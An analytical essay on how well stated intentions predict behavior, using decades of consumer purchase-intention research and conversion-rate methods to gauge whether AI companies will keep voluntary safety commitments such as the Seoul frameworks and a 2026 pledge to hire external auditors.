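# How well stated corporate intentions predict behavior, applied to AI companies' safety commitments

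## Stated intentions, commitments and compliance

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made many since 2023, including promises to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold back a model whose risks they cannot control. Governments have often accepted such promises where they have not passed laws, so it matters how often companies keep them.

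Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made a safety commitment with a deadline in December 2026, when they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The deadline came from a "nonbinding accord", in the words of the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses it faces no penalty.

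AI companies have no long history of hiring auditors by a deadline, so forecasters have to use evidence from other fields. Marketing researchers have spent about sixty years comparing what consumers say they will buy with what they then buy. Morwitz (2012) reviewed that work in *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* and concluded that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. It is an open question whether a shopper's plan to replace a car has much in common with Google's plan to hire an auditor, and the answer depends partly on what kind of statement each has made.

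### Intentions, plans, pledges and undertakings

A stated intention is anything a person or company says it plans to do, whether or not it promises to do it. The category is broad, so it helps to divide stated intentions by who hears them and the consequences of going back on them.

Market researchers typically ask how likely someone is to buy a product within a given number of months, and offer five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". The answer doesn't commit the respondent to anything. In one of Morwitz's examples, a consumer intends to buy a new car within six months, then loses a job or has to pay for a major home repair and keeps the old one, which we would not call breaking a promise. Less often, people buy when they had not planned to, as when someone has an accident and needs a car the next week.

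Investors or customers may act on a plan announced to them. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Investors learn from this what management expects to do and roughly on what condition. But if OpenAI listed early for business reasons, many would call it a change of plan.

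A pledge, used here to mean the same as "voluntary commitment", is a promise by the company. Critics can quote it back to the company, and employees who joined because of it can leave if the company breaks it, but nobody can sue to make the company keep it.

A legally binding undertaking is a promise or duty that a court or regulator can enforce. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a policy on severe risks (quoted by the research organisation METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The developer still decides much of what goes into the policy, but is then legally required to follow it.

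The distinction between a pledge and an undertaking is less sharp than this suggests, because a pledge can gain some legal force simply by being public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no enforcement mechanism in the pledges that AI companies made in 2023. But it added that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as an unfair or deceptive practice. President Trump's description of the 2026 accord as "morally binding" gives a court no comparable basis for enforcing it.

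### The main AI commitments

Four sets of commitments supply most of the evidence on AI companies.

The White House commitments came first. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight items in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, according to a government fact sheet reproduced in the Longterm Wiki. Among other things, the companies promised red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and public reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

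At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a policy on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The policy had to set thresholds above which risks would be intolerable, and the companies committed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. AGORA has the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

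A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding to any it finds. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 it counted twelve companies with one. Most frameworks contain some form of pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if required safeguards are not in place. Some companies word their frameworks much more firmly than others. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI outlined thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

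The most recent set of commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI), which executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signatories already had several of these practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Compliance on those points deserves less credit, since the companies only have to continue what they were already doing.

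### What counts as keeping a commitment

Compliance means doing what one committed to do, but scoring it is not simple. The table lists possible outcomes of the auditor promise for one company.

| Outcome | How it might look | Does it count as compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | The company signs a contract with an outside auditor by 31 December | Yes |
| Met late | It signs in March | No at the deadline; yes if the question is only whether it ever happened |
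| Met in part | The auditor examines one model and none of the others | Depends on how much of the promise the scorer requires |
| Reinterpreted | The company declares that a consultant it already pays is its external auditor | Yes on the company's reading, no on a stricter one |
| Rewritten before it applied | In mid-December everyone agrees to move the date to June | No by the first wording, yes by the revision if it meets the new date |
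| Never triggered | The promise covers only new frontier models, and the company trains none | Neither kept nor broken |
| Impossible to check | The company reports that it has an auditor but gives no name and no findings | Unknown to outsiders |
| Not met | No auditor and no new date | No |

Real commitments have run into most of these difficulties. At an earlier summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. It is unclear whether they were late or had broken their word, because a promise without a deadline sets no date after which a delay counts as a breach.

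Vague wording causes a similar problem. In the 2023 White House text, the companies agreed to "work toward" information sharing, to "prioritize" research on societal risks, and to commit "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. Almost any company could claim to have done these things. The promise to publish a report with every significant new model is much easier to score because the report either exists or does not, although people can still argue about which releases are "significant".

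Scope also limits what a compliance record can show. Where the 2023 commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and, for images, DALL-E 2. A company that signed and then released only weaker models never had to act on those parts. The problem is greater for pledges to pause if a model crosses a threshold. Until a model does, a company's clean record is very little evidence of how it would act, and in most cases the company itself judges whether the threshold has been crossed.

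Revisions also make compliance harder to measure. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained the changes in public, and METR found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks. A company can therefore weaken its framework, publish its reasons, and still comply with what it signed in Seoul, even if it has dropped the promise that outsiders were relying on. Scoring compliance against the first wording or a later one is valid, but the two measure different things, so a compliance figure means little unless we know which wording the scorer used. The first is usually better for forecasting whether a safeguard will exist when it is needed.

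Outsiders cannot score a company's compliance with a commitment if they cannot read its terms. The Trump administration's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of June 2026, was confidential when Nolan wrote *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that August. In September a coalition asked the president to release it, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The Seoul commitments have a milder version of this problem, since signatories may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details.

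### Base rates and calibration

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. When the cases are all people or companies that stated an intention, the share that acted on it is called the conversion rate.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories to the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework appear on METR's December 2025 list, a conversion rate of about 63 percent. METR made its count some ten months after the French summit, so the rate includes any companies that published late. It also doesn't account for what the frameworks contain. A strict reader of the Seoul text might require a framework to set conditions for halting both development and release. Only six of the sixteen meet that standard (Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), which lowers the rate to 38 percent.

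The choice of reference class changes the number just as much. Four more companies joined after Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows additions dated 7 February 2025, three days before the summit in France opened. Holding those companies to the same deadline seems harsh. We could also count only the six companies that made the auditor promise. All six had published a framework by December 2025, if we count xAI's framework as SpaceX's, because Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI and later reports list SpaceX in its place. That is a conversion rate of 100 percent, but it comes from six cases and a different kind of promise with a much longer lead time. The narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains less evidence, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other.

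A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecast probabilities imply. Suppose that in May 2024 one forecaster gave each of the sixteen signatories a 90 percent chance of publishing a framework by the end of 2025, and another gave each 60 percent. The first should have expected about 14 frameworks and the second between 9 and 10. Ten appeared, so the second was better calibrated. This is weak evidence of skill, because the companies signed the same text on the same day and faced many of the same pressures, which means their outcomes are not independent tests. Giving every company 60 percent also doesn't distinguish Anthropic, which published, from IBM, which is missing from METR's list.

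A conversion rate also leaves out what would have happened without a promise. Anthropic's framework counts among the ten, but Anthropic published it in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the Seoul promise can hardly have caused it.

### Three views of what a commitment tells a forecaster

Researchers hold three views on how much weight to give a stated intention. The first is that stated plans predict behavior well once the forecaster corrects for intention bias, the average gap between what people say they will do and what they do. The second is that past conduct and present incentives predict behavior better than statements do, and that statements add little to them. The third is that stating a commitment changes later conduct, so the promise partly causes the outcome as well as helping to predict it.

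The three views would lead the auditors to do different work. An auditor who trusts corrected statements would start from the promise and lower their confidence in it according to how often similar promises have failed. One who trusts conduct would spend little time on the accord and would find out which of the six companies already pay outside evaluators and what the others stand to lose by waiting. One who thinks commitments change conduct would check whether, in the week after signing, the company gave somebody the job, a budget and a date to report back. Most of the direct measurement behind all three views comes from consumers and other individuals, so applying it to companies relies on analogy.

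## The case that stated plans predict behavior once corrected for bias

Stated plans can be useful to a forecaster even if many people don't carry them out. Those who favor correcting the statements over ignoring them rely on people missing their plans at a fairly steady rate. Suppose that 43 percent of the households that planned to buy a car last year bought one, as did 13 percent of the others. A forecaster can apply both rates to this year's survey answers to get a reasonable estimate of sales.

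Companies rely heavily on consumers' stated plans. Morwitz cites a 1989 study in which 70 to 90 percent of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured and used purchase intentions. They may be wrong to do so. Better evidence comes from researchers who recorded what people said they would buy and later checked what they bought.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people whether they plan to buy a car in the next six months, but they mean different things by "yes". In *Anticipations and Purchases*, Juster (1964) proposed that each respondent has a fairly precise idea of how likely they are to buy and says yes if that probability exceeds a personal cut-off. One person says yes at a one-in-four chance, having only thought about a new car. Another says yes only after working out next year's budget and visiting dealers.

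A more firmly worded question raises the cut-off for answering yes. Fewer people say they "definitely" plan to buy than say they might, and the "definitely" group buys at a higher rate. Juster found this pattern when he compared groups of households that had answered differently worded questions.

The cut-off also hides differences among the people who say no. Some have no chance of buying and others have perhaps a 40 percent chance, but a yes/no question groups them together. If the economy improves and the group's average chance rises from 10 to 13 percent, sales go up even if nobody changes their answer. The five-point scale that market researchers typically use separates people more finely, but two respondents with the same chance of buying can still choose different answers, such as "probably" and "may or may not".

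Juster's solution was to ask for the probability itself. The scale in Juster (1966), *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, has eleven points, each labeled with a phrase and a number. Ten is "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", seven is "probable (7 in 10)", three is "some possibility (3 in 10)" and zero is "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)". In an earlier pilot near Detroit, only the midpoint had odds beside it ("50-50"), and answers clustered there. The clustering disappeared once every point had odds.

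The US Census Bureau tested the scale on about 800 households that had just answered its ordinary questions about buying plans in July 1964. Interviewers went back a few days later with the probability scale, and again in January 1965 to ask what each household had bought. For cars, Juster found that the probability answers explained about twice as much of the variation in purchases between households as the ordinary answers did, and that the ordinary answers added nothing once he took the probabilities into account. The result was weaker for household appliances, where the ordinary answers kept some predictive value of their own.

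Most of the gain came from households that an ordinary survey would have counted as non-buyers. Of the 300 households with no plan to buy a car, 180 also gave themselves a zero chance of buying within six, twelve and twenty-four months, and 8 of them (4 percent) bought one in the next six months. The other 120 put their chance above zero for at least one of those periods, and 24 of them (20 percent) bought. The scale also helped with the tenth of the sample who had answered "don't know" about their plans, since all of them gave a probability.

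The probability answers were also biased, though they unexpectedly understated purchases. On average, households gave themselves a 12 percent chance of buying a car within six months, but 17 percent bought one, even though strikes that autumn had made new cars scarce. The chance people gave for the next twelve months predicted their purchases over six months better than the six-month answer did. Juster took this as a sign that people answer such questions too cautiously. Probability answers therefore still need correcting. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz, 2002) likewise recommended asking for probabilities and then converting the answers.

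When an AI company signs an accord, it does something closer to answering "yes" than to rating its chance of complying on an eleven-point scale. The wording of the commitment helps set the cut-off, which is how likely the company must think it is to comply before it will sign. If Juster's reasoning applies to companies, one that says it "will stop development" should be more confident of complying than one that says it "may utilize" a procedure, and should comply more often. This is an analogy with households, and it assumes that companies choose their words with compliance in mind.

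### What a correlation of .53 means

Psychologists have also studied whether intentions predict many kinds of behavior besides shopping. In *The Theory of Reasoned Action*, Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988) pooled past research on a model in which intention is the best predictor of behavior. They found an average correlation of .53 between intention and behavior across 87 behaviors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

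A correlation of .53 between intention and behavior is strong. If half of a group intends to do something and half ends up doing it, that correlation means about three-quarters of the intenders act and about a quarter of the others do.

Squaring the correlation gives .28, so intentions account for 28 percent of the variance in behavior. Some of the other 72 percent is unavoidable because, as Juster pointed out, people either buy or don't, and even a perfect set of probabilities can't fully explain a yes/no outcome. Suppose half of a group has a true 80 percent chance of acting, the other half has a true 20 percent chance, and everyone reports their chance exactly. The correlation between their answers and what they then do is only .60.

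A correlation also doesn't measure whether people overstate their plans. If everyone in that group added 15 points to their answer, the correlation would stay at .60, but a forecast based on the average answer would be 15 points too high. That error matters a lot to someone forecasting sales or the number of companies that will hire an auditor.

We also can't infer from an average over 87 behaviors how predictable any one behavior is. Car buying looks less predictable. In the data Juster analyzed in 1964, buying plans explained 9 to 12 percent of the variance in what households spent on cars, appliances and other durable goods, a correlation of roughly .3 to .35. He called this very strong for household data, with some reason, since income explained less than 4 percent in an earlier study he used for comparison.

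### How most buyers can come from people with no plan

Even when planners are much more likely to buy than other people, they may account for a minority of purchases. Juster set this out in a simple formula:

x = pr + (1 − p)s

Here x is the share of all households that buy, p is the share with a plan, r is the share of planners who buy, and s is the share of non-planners who buy.

His 1964–65 results for cars cover 395 households. Of these, 49 said that they definitely, probably or might buy within six months, or that they didn't know, and 21 of them bought. The other 346 stated no plan for the next six months, and 46 of them bought. So p is 49/395 or .124, r is 21/49 or .429, and s is 46/346 or .133:

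x = (.124 × .429) + (.876 × .133) = .053 + .117 = .170

Households that planned to buy within six months were more than three times as likely to buy as the rest, but they made only 21 of the 67 purchases. Another 14 buyers had planned to buy later in the next twelve months or were unsure, and the remaining 32 had said they did not plan to buy in that period.

Counting the people who say they plan to buy can be a poor way to forecast total sales, because people without plans also buy. With the same numbers, if the purchase rate among people without plans (s) rises by two percentage points, total purchases rise by about 10 percent. The purchase rate among planners (r) would have to rise from 43 to 57 percent to produce the same increase. According to Juster, a survey of plans forecasts total sales well mainly when the share of people with plans happens to move together with the purchase rate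 of everyone else.

Companies can also adopt safety measures without first pledging to, so the absence of a pledge is weak evidence that a company won't act. Anthropic, for example, published its safety framework before the Seoul commitments existed, and a forecaster who looked only at signatories would have missed it.

### Correcting the answers

The most direct correction is to calculate a conversion rate for each group of respondents and apply it to the next survey. Suppose a new survey finds that 18 percent of households plan to buy, up from 12.4 percent. If planners still buy at a rate of 42.9 percent and non-planners at 13.3 percent, the forecast is (.18 × .429) + (.82 × .133), or 18.6 percent of households buying. A forecaster can use a separate rate for each answer, such as "definitely" or "probably", or combine the answers into planners and non-planners. More groups preserve more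 information, but each contains fewer people, so the rates are less reliable.

A new product has no record of how often stated intentions led to purchases, so market researchers borrow conversion rates from similar products. BASES is the best-known commercial model for this, and the rate people usually cite for it is that 75 percent of those who tick the top box, "definitely will buy", go on to buy. That rate does not hold for all purchases. Among the few households in Juster's sample that definitely planned to buy a car within six months, 42 percent did so. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) notes that market researchers have used several different sets of conversion rates.

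Conversion rates measure the gap between stated intentions and behavior but don't explain it. In 1979 Morrison published a model that divides the gap into three sources of error. People report their intentions imprecisely, their intentions change after the survey because of events such as a breakdown or a pay rise, and their answers may be too high or too low on average.

Suppose the average respondent states a 30 percent chance of buying, and Ann states 90 percent. The model moves Ann's answer part of the way back toward the average, because extreme answers tend to contain some error in the extreme direction. If we give her answer a weight of .8 and the average a weight of .2, we estimate her true intention at 78 percent. Now suppose there is a 25 percent chance that something changes her mind before she buys. Morrison treated a changed intention as a fresh draw from the whole population,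 which on average would be 30 percent. Ann's chance of buying is then (.75 × 78) + (.25 × 30), or 66 percent. Finally, if people overstate their chances by 10 points on average, we subtract 10 and get 56 percent. The same steps would give someone who stated a zero chance a 2 percent chance of buying.

Imprecise answers and changes of mind pull individuals toward the average but don't move the average itself. Across the whole sample, only the 10-point overstatement makes a difference, and the forecast is 20 percent. This is why a forecaster of total sales can use a much simpler version of the model, which Armstrong and colleagues wrote as:

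buyers(t) = mean intent(t) − bias(t−1)

The forecast is the average stated probability in this period's survey minus the previous period's bias, which is the gap between statements and purchases. If people gave an average probability of 30 percent last year and 20 percent bought, the bias was 10 points. If the average is 33 percent this year, the forecast is 23 percent. The bias can also be negative, as it was for cars in the 1964 experiment, where it was about −5 points and the forecaster would add about 5 points.

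Morrison's model implies a straight-line relationship between people's stated intention to buy and their likelihood of buying. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, reanalyzed several datasets and found that a straight line fit durable goods. For branded packaged goods they found a threshold, which suggests using different lines above and below it.

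Morrison also assumed that everybody is equally likely to have a change of mind. Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures*, dropped this assumption and gave people who intend to buy and people who don't separate probabilities of switching. The forecast becomes:

buyers = mean true intent × [1 + (switching probability of non-intenders − switching probability of intenders) × dispersion × share of true non-intenders]

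The dispersion term is 0 if everyone has the same chance of buying, and close to 1 if nearly everyone is either certain to buy or certain not to. When the two switching probabilities are equal, people who drop their plans to buy and people who buy without having planned to cancel out, and the forecast equals the mean. If people who didn't plan to buy are more likely to switch than those who did, there will be more buyers than the mean implies.

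Suppose true intent averages 20 percent, dispersion is .5, non-intenders switch with probability .4 and intenders with probability .1. The forecast share of buyers is 20 × [1 + (.3 × .5 × .8)], or 22.4 percent. A forecaster who knows nothing about switching can still set limits, because the difference between two probabilities must lie between −1 and 1. In this example the limits are 12 and 28 percent. Bemmaor found that for many existing products the actual share of buyers fell within such limits.

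These corrections give the same probability to everyone who gives the same answer. In *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, Sun and Morwitz (2010) built a model that also uses information about each person, such as income, occupation and the age of their car. They estimated that about 5 percent of people would say they planned to buy a car within a year when they didn't, while 13 percent would overstate a plan to buy a computer in seven to twelve months. The surveys dated from the late 1980s, when home computers were new, and they noted that people tend to exaggerate their demand for new and socially desirable technology. Among people who planned to buy a car, their model correctly classified 94 percent as buyers or non-buyers, compared with 80 percent for Morrison's model. They tested the models on the same households they had used to fit them, so these figures probably overstate how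 well the models would forecast.

### How much a yes can tell us

Manski (1990), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, looked at how much a forecaster could learn from yes/no answers in the best case, where people know their own chances of acting and say yes if they are more likely than not to act. Between 50 and 100 percent of those who say yes would then act, as would at most 50 percent of those who say no.

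If 12.4 percent of a sample says yes, the share that buys must be between 6.2 percent (half of those who said yes) and 56.2 percent (all of them plus half of everyone else). That range is too wide to help a car manufacturer. It is this wide even if respondents are honest and know themselves well, because a yes/no answer contains too little information. Manski considered asking for probabilities as one alternative.

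Real answers may not meet even this standard, and Manski's evidence was mixed. In the 1964 experiment, 13 of the 26 households that said they would definitely or probably buy a car within six months did so, which is exactly at the threshold.

Suppose each of the six companies that promised to hire external auditors signed because it thought it was more likely than not to comply, and that the companies estimated their chances correctly. We should then expect between three and six of them to comply. Companies can have other reasons to sign, such as good relations with the White House, so the expected number could be lower than three. To narrow the range, we need evidence beyond the promise itself, which the corrections described above take from past outcomes.

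### Whether corrected intentions beat past sales

A manager can often forecast this year's car sales well from last year's, without asking anyone what they plan to buy. Stated intentions, corrected for bias, are therefore useful only if they predict sales better than extending past sales does. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether they do.

They used three sets of data on cars and one on wireless telephone service:

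- In France, between 2,190 and 2,890 people a year reported their plans each October from 1977, covering the next 14 months.
- In the United States, the Census Bureau asked 4,000 to 12,000 people a year between 1961 and 1965 whether anyone in the family expected to buy a car within six months, and recorded purchases over twelve.
- A much larger American survey asked about 125,000 to 139,000 people at a time, between 1987 and 1989, when their household would next buy a new car. The researchers compared plans and purchases over six months.
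- For wireless service, a commercial firm asked people from 1993 to 1996 how likely they were to subscribe within two, three, six or twelve months. Only 100 people answered each version of the question in each round.

The benchmark forecast was that sales would equal those in the previous period. For wireless, which was growing quickly, the researchers added half of the past growth rate.

They compared it with four ways of correcting intentions. Two used conversion rates from the previous period, one with several groups of respondents and the other with just intenders and non-intenders. The "average intentions" method used the simple version of Morrison's model, and the "adjusted average" method used Bemmaor's. They also averaged the methods' forecasts, weighting each equally.

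The table gives each method's relative absolute error, which is its average error divided by that of a forecast that nothing will change. A score of .67 means the method's average error was a third smaller than that of the no-change forecast.

| Data (number of forecasts) | Past sales | Several groups | Two groups | Average intentions | Adjusted average | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
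| US cars, 1987–89, 6 months (3) | 1.00 | .91 | .91 | .55 | .48 | .57 |
| US cars, 1961–65, 12 months (4) | 1.00 | .67 | .67 | .67 | .67 | .67 |
| French cars, 14 months (10) | 1.00 | .92 | .79 | .97 | .73 | .74 |
| Wireless, 2 months (24) | .96 | .67 | .71 | .73 | .65 | .66 |
| Wireless, 3 months (12) | .96 | .65 | .68 | .69 | .63 | .64 |
| Wireless, 6 months (8) | .97 | .59 | .63 | .66 | .57 | .59 |
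| Wireless, 12 months (4) | .97 | .72 | .78 | .82 | .71 | .74 |

In every comparison, all the correction methods forecast more accurately than past sales did, and the combined forecast's errors were about a third smaller than those from past sales on average. Bemmaor's method was best or tied for best each time, but Armstrong and colleagues said they had no reason to expect this in advance. Without knowing the results, it would have been safer to choose the combined forecast, whose errors were about 5.5 percent smaller than those of a typical single method.

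The absolute gains were modest, at least for cars. About 20 percent of the French sample bought a car each year, and extending past sales was off by about 3.3 percent of purchases. The combination reduced this error to about 2.3 percent, which could still matter to a manufacturer deciding how many cars to build.

I would put more weight on the consistency of these results than on any single number.

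Three of the seven rows contain only three or four forecasts. The researchers chose products for which they expected plans to be informative, so their results don't show how well intentions predict sales of other products. An earlier comparison by Lee, Elango and Schnaars found that past sales predicted better than intentions. The plans and purchases also came from the same people, and answering a question about buying can change what someone buys. For wireless, the researchers checked their forecasts against subscription data from other households and from a firm that tracks the market, and intentions still predicted better than past sales.

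All four methods use past behavior as well as stated plans. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that stated plans improved forecasts that already drew on past behavior.

### The need for past outcomes

All four methods need a record of what happened after earlier statements. Conversion rates come from earlier buyers and non-buyers, the bias in Morrison's model is estimated from the previous period, and Bemmaor's switching probabilities depend on past conversion rates. Armstrong and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about new products, which have no past sales.

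The record also has to come from a period that resembles the one being forecast. The 1964 car figures come from months when strikes limited supply, so some people who would have bought a new car couldn't get one. A forecaster who used the bias from those months to correct a forecast for a normal year would probably have predicted too few sales.

Where there is no record, Sun and Morwitz suggested running a small pilot study, borrowing the correction from a closely related product, or making simplified assumptions. Their data show that a forecast can depend heavily on how a borrowed correction is applied. In their main car sample, 9.9 percent of households planned to buy within a year and 5.0 percent bought one. In the computer sample, 21.5 percent planned to buy and 12.2 percent bought one. Suppose we knew only the computer buying plans and had to borrow the correction from cars. There were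 about half as many car buyers as planned buyers, and applying that ratio gives a forecast of 10.9 percent, which is fairly close. Subtracting the car bias of 4.9 points instead gives 16.6 percent, which is much too high. Both methods are reasonable, and we would have had little basis for choosing between them before seeing the computer purchases.

Forecasting the auditor promise also requires borrowing a conversion rate from another promise. The rate for the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is about 63 percent, but it comes from a single round, so we can't check whether it is stable. A forecaster who uses it must also assume that hiring an auditor is about as hard for a company as publishing a policy. Pause pledges are even harder to forecast. If the conditions for a pause have never arisen, there are no outcomes from which to estimate a correction, and a forecaster would have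 to borrow one from a different kind of promise.

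## When consumers' stated plans predict well and when they fail

A forecaster who has to use another promise's conversion rate should choose a promise that is similar in the ways that affect follow-through. Consumer research helps identify those ways, because people carry out some kinds of plans much more reliably than others.

### Armstrong's six conditions

In 1985 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong listed six conditions under which stated intentions should be useful. The event must matter to the respondent, and the respondent must have a plan, be able to carry it out, be unlikely to learn anything that would change it, be the person who decides, and report the plan correctly. Armstrong and colleagues used this list to choose cars and wireless service for their comparison of stated intentions with past sales.

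People usually think about a car for some time before they buy one. If a purchase matters little to them, they may not have considered it before the survey, and they could easily give a different answer a week later. By analogy, a promise that a company's executives had to argue over should predict its behavior better than one they approved quickly, although a promise that is expensive to keep also gives the company more reason to break it.

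Many small purchases don't meet the second condition, having a plan. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of someone who has no plan to buy a candy bar in the next month but realizes that they probably will. Juster's probability scale can pick up this kind of purchase. The condition applies mainly to people who say they will buy, since nobody needs a plan not to buy. For a company, the equivalent of having a plan is having a budget and a schedule for the work, rather than just agreeing that the work would be a good idea.

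Consumers sometimes can't carry out their plans. In one of Morwitz's examples, the manufacturer delays the product a buyer was waiting for. An AI company could similarly sincerely promise to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service and then find that it doesn't know how.

Other consumers could still buy but no longer want to. Morwitz gives the examples of a new car getting worse quality ratings than expected and interest rates rising. Such news is more likely to arrive over a longer forecast period. For an AI developer, similar news might be that a rival is about to release a stronger model.

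Surveys often don't meet the fifth condition, because they ask one person about a whole household. The French car survey, for example, asked whether "you (or some member of your household)" planned to buy. The person who answered might not have been the one who would choose or pay for the car. By analogy, it matters who signed a company's promise, because policy staff may negotiate one that the chief executive and product managers later have to honor.

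The sixth condition covers honest mistakes as well as lies. The literature review in *Whose data can we trust* (2019) lists respondents' systematic biases among researchers' explanations for poor forecasts. Forecasters can correct for a steady bias, but not for one that changes without warning. By analogy, companies that sign an accord to please a new government may overstate their intentions more than they did under the previous government.

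Armstrong and colleagues accepted that some respondents' circumstances would change, but they did not expect this to affect forecasts from a large enough sample much over a year. Someone forecasting the behavior of six AI companies can't assume the same. One company's change of mind moves the result by 17 percentage points, and one event, such as a competitor's new model, could change several companies' plans at once.

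The six conditions are sensible, but the comparison with past sales gives them only limited support. Armstrong and colleagues expected intentions to be less useful for wireless service than for cars, because subscribing was a less important decision, needed less planning, and involved a technology that was changing quickly. The gains were about the same for both. On average, their combined forecasts had about 66 percent of the error of a no-change forecast, both across the three sets of car results and across the four wireless horizons.

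This may be because the wireless market was growing fast, which made a forecast of "no change" easy to beat. Stated plans can therefore be worth collecting even when people often abandon them, if the alternative is to extrapolate from a past that no longer applies. This applies fairly directly to AI companies, because forecasters have little history to extrapolate from.

### Which purchases intentions predict best

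The six conditions came from expert judgment. In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) took a more empirical approach to finding what makes intentions more or less accurate. In the version published in 2007, they found that intentions correlated more closely with purchases in some situations than in others. The table gives four of these comparisons, with a corporate analogy for each.

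| Closer link between intention and purchase | Weaker link | Corporate analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing products | New products | Repeating a safety test the company already runs, compared with hiring its first external auditor |
| Durable goods | Non-durable goods | A large, planned step such as setting up an audit team, compared with small routine tasks |
| Short time horizons | Long time horizons | A promise due this month, compared with one due in two years |
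| A specific brand or model | A whole product category | Naming the auditor and the models it will examine, compared with promising "external review" |

Specific plans can correlate more closely with purchases than general plans do, even if a smaller share of people follow through on them. Someone who plans to buy a particular model of car and buys a different one has not carried out that plan, but would have carried out a plan to "buy a car". The same could be true of companies, because a detailed promise gives a forecaster more information but also contains more terms that the company could fail to meet.

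*On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* suggested that the systematic errors in people's stated purchase intentions probably have different sources for durable goods and for packaged goods. A forecasting correction that works for cars may therefore not work for shampoo. Similarly, how often AI companies keep promises to publish documents may be a poor guide to whether they will keep promises to delay products.

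### How novelty affects follow-through

In most AI safety commitments, companies promise to do something they haven't done before, so the finding on new products is relevant here. *As time goes by* (Alexander, Lynch and Wang, 2008) reports four field studies comparing "really new" products with "incrementally new" ones. People followed through less often on plans to buy the really new products, and the gap grew over time. *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using* (Alexander, 2008), a doctoral dissertation on the same subject, gives details of several studies.

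In August and September 2004, 2,692 members of an online panel went through a list of 28 entertainment and communication products. They marked the ones they owned and, among the rest, the ones they intended to get within six months. Anyone who intended to get a product then rated it on four points:

- how certain they were of its benefits
- how well they understood the trade-off between its costs and benefits
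- how much they would have to change their behavior to get those benefits
- whether it would let them do things they couldn't easily do already

Alexander reversed the first two ratings, added all four to get a newness score between 4 and 20, and averaged the scores for each product. Newness here is different from age. Flat-screen and streaming television came out in the same year, but flat screens had the lowest score (8.87) and streaming had the second highest (11.32). Blogging services scored highest, at 11.77.

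Novelty discouraged people from planning to get a product at all. Non-owners were over four times as likely to intend to get the least new products as the newest. We might expect the few who did plan to start a blog to be unusually keen, and so unusually likely to start one.

People were less likely to follow through on plans to get the newest products than on plans to get less new ones. Four months after people stated their plans, Alexander contacted 1,622 of those who had planned to get at least one of 22 products (the ten least new and the twelve newest). The 620 who replied reported on 1,738 intentions. The estimated follow-through rate was between 28 and 37 percent for flat-screen televisions and between 13 and 19 percent for blogging services. By analogy, a forecaster should expect companies to follow through less often on commitments that require them to change how they work than on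 commitments that extend an existing practice.

I trust the direction of this result more than its size. The participants still had about two months left to act, so the conversion rates are not final, and Alexander relied on what participants said they had bought. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of intentions suggests, because there were only 22 products. When he reanalyzed the data product by product, the effect of newness was not statistically significant on its own (p = .22), but it was significant after he accounted for price and how many people already owned each product (p = .02).

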